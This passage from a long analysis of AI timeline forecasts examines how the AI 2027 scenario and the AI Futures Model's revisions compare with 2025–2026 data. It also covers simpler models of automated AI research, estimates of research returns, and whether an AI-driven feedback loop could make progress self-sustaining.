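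The corrected curve was fairly flat in 2025 and became steep in 2026, so the 1.04x score, based on the first year of data, could not test the acceleration that the scenario depends on. The comparison is even less favourable under the AI 2027 team's newer model, whose version of an AI-2027-speed path has a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, about 17 times the earlier figure of three work weeks. The scenario therefore has no single horizon prediction for that date, but the record is well below both figures.

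The uplift comparison is less certain. Todd's 1.2x estimate is from April, and AI may have contributed much more since then. By November there was a claim, based on data from inside the laboratories, that the acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Outside graders and critics

*Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 with results up to early October and concluded that progress was about a month late. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. A few days later, a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% on OSWorld-Verified, above the 65% that the scenario had predicted for the original test.

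A commenter thought this far too generous because the 82% came from letting the model make several attempts in parallel and choosing the best. With that method, scores had risen by 12 points in six months, while the scenario required 15 points in five, so progress was a third slower than predicted. Since May they had risen by only 1.8 points, a rate more than 60% slower than predicted. The commenter also objected to switching versions of OSWorld, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 36% on the revision. The reviewer answered that OpenAI's Operator scored lower on the revision, at 31% compared with 38% on the original, and the commenter withdrew the claim that OSWorld progress was obviously slow.

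Much of this dispute is about test conditions. A comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* gives Claude Opus 4 about 67% on SWE-bench with a minimal agent. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5% for Opus 4.1, and the outside review used 80% for the same model. The scenario didn't specify the test conditions, so a grader could place performance in the summer of 2025 either below the scenario's starting point or most of the way to its target.

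Observer (2026) credited AI 2027 with predicting the uneven success of agents but thought it placed AI's effect on employment too late. The scenario has AI taking some jobs in late 2026, while Observer pointed to an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, against 4.4% overall. Those figures are weak evidence of an error because they don't show how much of the difference AI caused.

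titotal's critique went well beyond the graph. It argued that the timelines model had very little empirical support, and in particular that no data justified horizons growing faster than exponentially. It also objected that the authors had replaced their own statistical fit for RE-Bench with judgment, and showed that very different curves could fit the same horizon data. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks should be far easier than going from one day to ten, so doublings should speed up at some point. Lifland had given this a 45% probability in the original model. Without it, he thought, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was significantly less likely but still had more than a 10% chance.

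AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. A revised version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, and still a roughly 25% to 40% probability of one by the end of 2027. The response defended the model as the least bad one available. Lifland accepted that its many hand-set parameters were a reason to distrust it. Other readers worried that the mathematics gave the story undeserved credibility, since neither the plot nor the graph came from the model. The graphing error supports that complaint, because nobody noticed for two months that the curve didn't match the model.

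Second Thoughts objected more broadly that people who expect a takeoff and people who expect slow, complicated progress make much the same predictions until very capable AI exists. If so, even a perfect grade for 2025 and 2026 would be weak evidence about 2027. Lifland disagreed and expected some useful signs before then, though he agreed there might be no conclusive evidence. Such signs are most likely to appear in time horizons and research uplift, because the scenario has both rising unusually fast in 2026.

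## The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the separate forecasts behind AI 2027 with a single model that runs from the present to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that AI would take over coding three to five years later than previously forecast. The group then revised its dates twice in eight months, and by August 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was back in 2027.

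### Three stages

The first stage ends with the arrival of an Automated Coder, defined as an AI that, using 5% of the company's compute, gets as much coding done alone as the human coders would without AI. Until then, people and AI share the work. The model combines coding tasks using a substitution parameter of ρ = −2, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit overall output. In the model, a hundredfold increase in coding labour also produces only a tenfold increase in speed, because adding parallel labour brings diminishing returns.

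As in other models, a shortage of compute for experiments limits how much extra coding labour can speed up research, but the size of that limit is largely a guess. The forecasters' 90% range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human. Kwa summarised the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. As effective compute grows, AI moves up the same scale and continues past the human range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times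 the median researcher's taste. Kwa has no idea whether anyone that far above the median could find ideas 50 times as good.

Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, and it raises software efficiency (S) through the Jones equation. In the third stage AI does all the research, and what happens next depends mainly on taste. Let m be the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. If compute and coding stay fixed,

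growth rate of S = constant · S^(m − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if m exceeds β, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β corresponds to r in simpler models. With Lifland's median settings in December, m was below β, and each doubling of research uplift would have taken 20% longer than the one before. Doublings became shorter in 38% of his simulations. Even without a singularity, growing compute can lead to superintelligence in the model, and the median simulation took about five years to reach it from an Automated Coder. Lifland himself expected two years and Kokotajlo one and a half. Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the model did mainly because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

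### How a time horizon sets the threshold

The December model uses METR's horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It first simulates the growth of effective compute with human researchers alone, to estimate the effective compute at each AI model's release date. The forecasters can then plot horizons against effective compute instead of time, and extend the line to the horizon they think an Automated Coder requires. The effective compute at that point is where an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks automated must reach 100%. The curve must also match their estimate of today's coding uplift.

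With effective compute on the axis, forecast horizons grow more slowly if investment slows and faster if AI speeds up research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that, under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. This estimate assumes that horizons depend on compute in the way the paper proposes, and the paper has limited experimental evidence for this.

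A commenter on the LessWrong post thought a straight line against calendar time would predict progress better until shortly before an Automated Coder arrives. In data on semiconductors up to 2010, time predicted progress slightly better than cumulative investment. Another reader cited a study by Nagy and co-workers of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production was a slightly better predictor than time. The two usually grow together, so past data can hardly show which predicts better. Their predictions would diverge if compute growth slowed.

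### Why the new model predicted later dates

With median settings, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The forecasters attribute about two years of the difference to the new model's smaller estimate of how much AI helps with research before that point. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, as did counting experimental compute as an input. New parameter estimates added another year. With plain exponential growth in horizons, the old model's date was September 2028, a little over three years before the new model's.

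The old model treated research speed as if ideas never got harder to find, so permanently doubling that speed would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency (S) forever. The forecasters hadn't realised they were making this assumption. Under the Jones equation, a one-off doubling of research input raises the growth rate only for a while. As S rises above its old path, further progress gets harder, and growth falls back to its former rate. S ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been, or about 2.4 times as high at r = 1.25. The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug.

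New data contributed much less. METR's 80% horizon grew more slowly than expected, which accounted for about seven months of the five-year revision. The forecasters left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% horizon. Most of the revision corrected mistakes that they could have found in April 2025.

### How hard each doubling is

The model's results are most sensitive to the "doubling difficulty growth factor". This is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute needed to double the horizon, divided by the number needed for the previous doubling. At a factor of 1, every doubling takes the same number of orders of magnitude. At 0.9, each takes 10% fewer than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as many as the first, and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

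The effect of this factor depends on the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. In December, Kokotajlo put the necessary 80% horizon at three years and Lifland put it at 125 years, where a year is 2,000 working hours. The table's calculations start from an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, on the assumption that the first doubling takes four months and effective compute grows steadily.

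| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date at a factor of 0.9 | Date at a factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | mid-2028 | late 2029 |
| 3 years | 12.6 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| 125 years | 17.9 | late 2028 | early 2032 |

The choice between one month and 125 years moves the date by about a year at 0.9 and by three and a half years at 1.

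In the full model the differences are larger, because the growth of compute and research staff slows after the next few years. The range of 2028 to 2049 in Kwa's METR note comes from changing this factor alone, and a factor of 1 gives 2049. With Kokotajlo's lower requirement, a factor of 1 gave 2034, or 2030 if horizons doubled every four months. The model also accepts factors above 1, which can make the date arbitrarily late.

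Kokotajlo and Lifland favour a factor below 1 on theoretical grounds. Some future AI will presumably outperform people on tasks of any length. Its horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential never gets there. Kokotajlo illustrates this with a toy model in which a person's performance after time t is h₀ + ht and an AI's is a₀ + at. The AI starts ahead (a₀ > h₀) but improves more slowly with time (a < h), so the person catches up at

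t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

As AI gets better at using extra time, a approaches h and the horizon goes to infinity.

A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's site found this unconvincing. He estimated that a software engineer spends about ten years of a career actually engineering software, so an AI with a longer horizon would already be superhuman. Its horizon would still be finite, just as chess programs beat every human without solving infinitely long puzzles. He also objected that performance doesn't rise in a straight line with time, for people or machines. Kokotajlo agreed but said that curves give the same qualitative result. He accepted that an exponential with a lower requirement was a reasonable alternative, which users can select.

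The physicist thought a one-month horizon might be enough. Kwa considered even three years overkill for automating enough coding that experiments and taste become the main limits on research, and Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was overkill. The two settings are hard to vary separately because anyone who switches to a plain exponential has probably also changed what they mean by a long horizon. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should keep his requirement fixed when he made that switch. Kwa's range of 21 years comes from changing one setting while holding the other fixed, so it probably overstates how uncertain a consistent forecaster would be.

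Another reader argued that an infinite horizon is a property of METR's scale. If AI reaches a given horizon at a lower level of capability than expected, that doesn't by itself make AI at that level any better at research, so the forecast date shouldn't move much. One of the forecasters replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence of an Automated Coder. That is true if the horizon was measured, but less clear if it was extrapolated, because the shape of the extrapolation comes from the same theoretical argument.

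### Why the record fits both settings

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about one hour in February 2025. If the first doubling takes four months and effective compute grows steadily, the two settings predict the following horizons.

| Date | Factor of 1 | Factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 8 hours | 10.5 hours |
| February 2027 | 64 hours | about 420 hours |
| February 2028 | 512 hours | about 3.8 million hours |

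METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both predictions for that month, 8 and 10.5 hours, lie well inside that interval. Choices in the analysis matter as much as the roughly 30% difference between the predictions. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one possible correction would lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

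The two curves separate quickly after that, but METR's main suite stopped giving reliable values once horizons reached 16 hours. In December, Kokotajlo had worried that METR would have basically given up measuring horizons by 2027, when the difference between the curves should become obvious.

Even precise measurements of time horizons wouldn't determine the factor, because it relates horizons to effective compute, which nobody observes. If horizons start to grow faster, later doublings may require less effective compute, or software efficiency may be growing faster while each doubling requires as much effective compute as the one before.

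The faster trend since 2024 has the same ambiguity. Kokotajlo thought it plausible but unlikely that this was the upturn that theory predicts a year or two before horizons become infinite. His reasons were that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, which nobody expects to go to infinity, and that the growth of reinforcement learning was a good alternative explanation. So he expected the pace to fall back towards the old seven-month doubling time. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* said Kokotajlo had already seen signs of this in the result for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The slowdown he expected has not come, but fast, steady growth is still compatible with a factor of 1.

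titotal, whose critique had exposed the problems in the AI 2027 timelines model, wanted the forecasters to validate the new one against actual data. He thought METR's exponential had held up well for nearly a year, unlike the superexponential growth in AI 2027, and that the group therefore had to make a strong case for trusting its new model. His request was fair, but the data of 2026 don't favour the original exponential. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have been 3.3 hours in February 2026, below the whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6. An exponential fits only with the faster doubling time seen since 2024.

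### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again in August. These medians are the forecasters' own, which they reached by adjusting the model's output.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
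|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The December dates are as the group reported them in April. The December announcement itself gave slightly later dates, 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland.

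In April both forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. METR had moved to its new suite, and newly tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he requires for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon started at one hour and doubled at a constant rate, his shorter doubling time would bring the Automated Coder forward by 19 months, and his lower requirement would bring it forward by another six. The effects are smaller if later doublings get easier, as he assumes.

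Some of this revision reflected measurement rather than progress. METR's trend had become faster partly because METR changed its tasks, and the lower requirement was based on one person's judgment of one AI model. But revenue growth also supported shorter timelines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached an annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing tenfold a year. Kokotajlo had said in December that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would shorten his timelines.

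The August update moved Kokotajlo's median by about another seven months and Lifland's by five or six. It also specified that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown wouldn't count against the August dates. The supplementary material had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, although the forecasters had hardly considered them in practice.

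Some changes to the model in August worked in the opposite direction. The old code assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. As AI began to help, this assumption understated how much effective compute produced each gain in the horizon, and made the predicted dates too early. The new version also simulates the leading company's training run, since a better algorithm is little use until someone trains a system with it. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

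The time Kokotajlo expected to wait for an Automated Coder fell from almost four years in December to 15 months in August. Lifland's median moved two years earlier over the same period, but his 10th percentile stayed in mid-2027. Based on what he had learned, he thought a long delay was less likely, but he didn't think an Automated Coder was any more likely to arrive within the next year.

### The uplift anchor

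In February Kwa argued that even rough estimates of coding uplift counted against a date as late as 2049. If AI had automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later (an uplift of 1.6x), automation was rising steeply enough that it should be nearly complete before about 2045. A member of the AI Futures team replied that nobody knew enough about uplift to make the estimates much tighter, but by August forecasting from uplift had become the team's favourite method.

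Their simplest version extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI has no effect. Kokotajlo puts today's coding uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives the following dates.

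| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | June 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The dates are much closer together than those from the horizon method. If the true gain from AI is half what Kokotajlo believes, the arrival comes one doubling, or five months, later. The doubling time matters more, because an error in it changes the whole forecast time to arrival in proportion.

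The doubling time is also the least well-measured input. It comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If staff always overstate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but if their enthusiasm grows with each release, the estimate will be too short. METR's first trial is hard to fit into the formula because it found an uplift of 0.84x, which makes uplift minus 1 negative, and doubling it would only make it more negative.

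In the full model, uplift also determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The forecasters enter today's uplift and its growth rate, and the software calculates the point where AI can do all the coding. According to figures that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's site, this method gave a median of October 2027 and accounted for about half the weight in Kokotajlo's forecast. That median is seven months earlier than the simple extrapolation, even though the full model typically requires an uplift of 32x. In the full model, uplift grows faster as coding approaches full automation, so part of the forecast still depends on an acceleration that nobody has observed.

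Another reader questioned whether forecasters can tell from a speedup of human coders when a company could do without them. If people supply something essential, the reader argued, a company with no coders would produce nothing, however much AI multiplies each coder's output. One of the forecasters replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work until it can do all of it. The reader answered that building a component to a programmer's plan is different from planning the whole system, and later added that managers might stop needing coders before uplift reached 32x, or long after.

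Under the formula L/(1−f), an uplift of 20x corresponds to 95% automation and 32x to about 97%, but no finite uplift corresponds to 100%. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem with an automation curve that levels off at 105% and so passes 100%. Kwa calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary, and in his own simpler model, automation never reaches 100%.

### The revenue anchor

The other new method treats the leading AI developer's annualised revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The index rises about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but the forecasters expect less and use a median of five- to sevenfold for the current rate. They then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when an Automated Coder arrives.

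That guess has a moderate effect on the date. If Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July 2026 grew sixfold a year, it would reach $500 billion in September 2027 and $5 trillion around the end of 2028. A tenfold disagreement about the threshold therefore moves the date by about 15 months, as long as growth doesn't slow.

Readers trusted the revenue anchor least. Revenue can grow without better AI if more customers adopt the same product or generous financing inflates sales. Competition can also hold revenue down while capabilities improve. The forecasters acknowledge most of this, including the effect of devoting more compute to customers, but they account for it only through the numbers they choose.

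### Whether three agreeing methods are stronger than one

With Kokotajlo's settings, horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Kokotajlo said he guessed the parameters without doing the arithmetic beforehand, and the team then calculated the results.

The agreement is still some evidence, because the methods have different weaknesses. METR's tasks may be too tidy, but that can't inflate Anthropic's revenue, and exaggeration in a staff survey can't lengthen the time horizon METR measures.

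The three methods are much less independent than three separate forecasts would be. Each method sets only the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then calculates when AI will reach that level. If compute grows more slowly than the model projects, all three dates will be too early. The methods also rely on overlapping recent evidence. Coding agents became much more useful in late 2025 and 2026, which lengthened time horizons, raised reported uplift and increased revenue at the same time. If that was a single burst of progress, all three methods are extrapolating from it.

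One person also chose all the thresholds. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder soon may pick a one-year horizon, a 20x uplift and a modest revenue without intending them to agree. The team concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

The disagreement between forecasters is a better guide to the uncertainty. In August Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same data and software, yet their medians were 26 months apart. Part of the difference comes from Lifland's adjustments for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data, which none of the three methods covers. One reader thought that if such close collaborators could not persuade each other, outsiders had little reason to change their views, while another thought the disagreement was itself informative.

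## Small models of automated AI research

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to tell which of them is responsible for a forecast. Other researchers have modelled only the loop in which AI speeds up research and research improves AI. Their models have only one or two equations, so a reader can work out by hand what each model implies for 2025 and 2026.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

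In February 2026 Thomas Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model to eight parameters in his research note for METR, which took him about 15 hours. With S for software efficiency, L for human labour, C for compute and f for the share of research tasks that AI can automate, his model is

growth rate of S = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

f/(1−f) = (C·S/E₅₀)^v

The top line is the Jones equation with labour and compute as separate inputs. The bottom line is the S-shaped automation curve, written as odds. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises from there.

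| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. He samples the uncertain values independently and runs the model on each set. In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. The date is most sensitive to β and v, but it moves past 2036 only if both are unfavourable. The split between labour and compute matters little because both grow quickly.

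In most runs, software efficiency also rises between a thousandfold and ten-million-fold by 2035. Over nine years, that is average growth of 2.2x to 6x a year, about the range of estimates for today. Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. AI never automates everything, and the tasks left to people always limit the gains from automating the others. Software progress in the model can't accelerate unless inputs grow, because even with the most favourable values, α times v is 0.23, below the lowest β of 0.3.

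The model's prediction for 2026 follows from the second equation. Labour uplift is 1/(1−f), so uplift minus 1 equals f/(1−f), which grows exponentially if effective compute does. The AI Futures team extrapolates the same pattern, but Kokotajlo has uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. At Kwa's 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, it doubles every 5 to 14 months, or every nine months with the middle value of 1/v. Much of the difference between their forecasts comes from this doubling time.

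| Case | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low start, slow automation | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| Middle values | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| High start, fast automation | 2.0x | 2.5x | 4.6x | 6.5x |

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6x for Anthropic in April lies between the low and middle cases, as do most of the gains of 1.4x to 2x that technical workers reported to METR in a survey published in May. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in April, well above the high case. The record therefore fits Kwa's model if one discounts the Anthropic survey, but this is a weak test because the model's forecast for the end of the year ranges from 1.6x to 6.5x.

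Research output is a stricter test of Kwa's model. With the middle value of α, about 0.21, a labour uplift of 2.2x raises research output by only 18%. METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October, but in Kwa's model, doubling research output through labour alone would require an uplift of 27x, or 7x with his highest α. If METR is right and AI caused most of the change, Kwa gives extra labour too little weight.

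### What happens after full automation

The research group Forethought has studied what happens once AI does all AI research. In its March 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume a fixed stock of chips and conclude that the feedback from AI improving AI could outweigh diminishing returns, so that progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden followed with a paper on how fast and how large such an intelligence explosion would be.

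Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. It concludes that progress from software alone would more likely than not accelerate after full automation, and that progress from a loop that includes chip production would very likely accelerate eventually. A weak software loop would therefore delay an explosion but not rule it out.

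This conclusion depends heavily on how much extra researchers contribute. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, compares this with the even larger effect in Chan and colleagues' model. GATE and Kwa assume a much smaller effect.

| Model | Effect on the pace of software progress of doubling research labour |
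|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6x |
| Eth and Davidson | 2x |
| GATE, before converting labour to money | 1.3x |
| Kwa | 1.07x to 1.27x |

If doubling labour doubles the pace, progress accelerates after full automation whenever β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is below 1. If doubling labour adds only 27% to the pace, acceleration requires β to be below 0.35. Two modellers can therefore agree on β and still disagree on whether an explosion follows.

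Naam argues that the evidence supports even weaker returns than Kwa's. He finds that in the larger experiments with AI agents working in parallel, success on hard problems rises no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents. At that rate the loop could not sustain itself. But he accepts that more agents can solve separate problems faster, and much AI research consists of small, separate improvements. His evidence counts most against a sudden conceptual breakthrough, which he expects a self-sustaining loop would need.

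*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time each round of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. This is a more precise version of the objection about delays, which Davidson's reviewer also raised. If each round takes three months and squares the total gain so far, software efficiency goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. This is much faster than exponential growth, but efficiency is still finite on every date.

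Forethought's models make no distinctive prediction for 2025 or 2026, because AI had not automated research by then. The record can therefore test only their input values, especially r.

### Estimates of the return to research

Estimating r requires the growth rates of both software efficiency and research input. Cunningham and colleagues collect several published estimates of software progress. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, triples each year. Whitfill and colleagues put the gain from all stages of development at 3.5x a year, and Ho put it at 10x in a 2026 essay. Gundlach and colleagues found pretraining gains of 1.5x a year for small systems and 2.5x for the largest.

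Research input includes people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. These shares show how much each input matters, because a company that minimises its costs buys more of each input until an extra dollar spent on any of them brings the same gain. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input tripled.

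| Estimate of software progress | Growth per year | r if research input triples yearly | r if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and co-workers, small systems | 1.5x | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gundlach and co-workers, largest systems | 2.5x | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ho and co-workers, pretraining | 3x | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Whitfill and co-workers, all stages | 3.5x | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Ho, all stages | 10x | 2.1 | 3.3 |

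The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Pretraining estimates leave out reinforcement learning and other later stages, which have driven much of the recent progress. Estimates for all stages include those gains, but some of them may be one-off, and the compute used to train systems since 2024 is uncertain. As Chan and colleagues warned, estimates made while compute was growing probably overstate the progress possible with a fixed stock of chips.

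Uncertainty about research input is nearly as large. The staff figures count all employees, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If running these systems had made up just 5% of research spending throughout, total research input would have been growing about 4.5-fold a year. With software efficiency still tripling each year, r would fall from 1 to 0.7. But dividing one growth rate by the other assumes steady growth, so the result is least reliable when AI's role changes this quickly.

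The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides a cleaner measure of both input and output. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each step, and both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup. If that rate were constant, the whole gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. Estimates of r for large systems seldom have input data this detailed. However, METR calls the 16-hour figure very uncertain, and progress on small systems may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

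### Estimates of substitutability

Researchers can try to infer from prices how far labour can replace experimental compute. As compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies buy more of it per researcher. If halving its relative price doubles the compute they use per researcher, the two inputs fit Kwa's equation, where ρ is zero. If compute per researcher less than doubles, ρ is negative. Whitfill and Wu used this method in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues considered the results inconclusive.

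One reason is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose a company's experimental compute triples in a year while its number of researchers doubles. If small experiments remain useful, compute per researcher has risen by half. If experiments must keep up with training runs that grow fourfold, the company can run only three-quarters as many, and each researcher gets fewer than half as many as before. The same spending data can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether compute or researchers have become scarcer.

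The AI Futures Model uses a median ρ of −0.15, which with equal weights caps the gain from unlimited labour at about 100x. Kwa thinks the difference between this value and zero matters little before full automation, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times in his runs. It matters much more in Forethought's scenario, where AI labour could grow by many orders of magnitude while the stock of chips stays the same. The record of 2023 to 2026 provides little evidence about that scenario, because companies were adding people and chips together.

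### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use these estimates to ask whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or chips. Their measure is the product described earlier, here called loop strength (G):

G = r × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log software efficiency)

Progress accelerates by itself if G exceeds 1. The paper sets r at 1 and the last term at 6.5, so G exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

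For comparison, they take the 4x gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and they think 4x is very likely an overestimate. The calculation is also rough because it combines a survey about one model with the index score of another.

It also treats a gain in staff productivity as a gain in all research effort. A 2024 estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour has a weight of one third in research, a 4x gain in labour productivity multiplies research effort by only about 1.6.

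| AI's effect since February 2025 | Gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point | G | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x, applied to all research | 4x | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8x |
| 4x, applied to labour only | 1.6x | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5x |
| Greenblatt's 1.6x, applied to labour only | 1.2x | 1.0% | 0.06 | 16x |

The loop is too weak in every row, but this result depends on r. At Ho's figure of 10x a year for software growth, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the top row would exceed it. In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

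These figures are also averages over more than a year, while the condition depends on how much the next improvement adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more now than before. Anthropic's surveys gave 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4x for Mythos Preview, which were about six months of progress apart on its own index. Six months at the usual pace is about seven points, so the doubling works out to 10% per point. Even the staff's own figures therefore put the recent gain below 15%, though not far below.

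AI can speed up progress even if the loop strength, G, is below 1, which is too low for progress to become self-sustaining. If G stays constant and companies keep adding people and chips at the same rate, the model implies that capabilities eventually grow 1/(1−G) times as fast as they would without AI's help. That is 1.2 times as fast at a G of 0.19 and 2.3 times at 0.56.

The public record so far fits the weaker values. If r is 1, research input triples, and training compute grows three- to fourfold, the model predicts a gain of 14 to 16 ECI points a year before counting any help from AI, close to the observed rate. This is only modest evidence, because the 6.5 figure comes from the same index and the full effect of a stronger loop would take time to appear.

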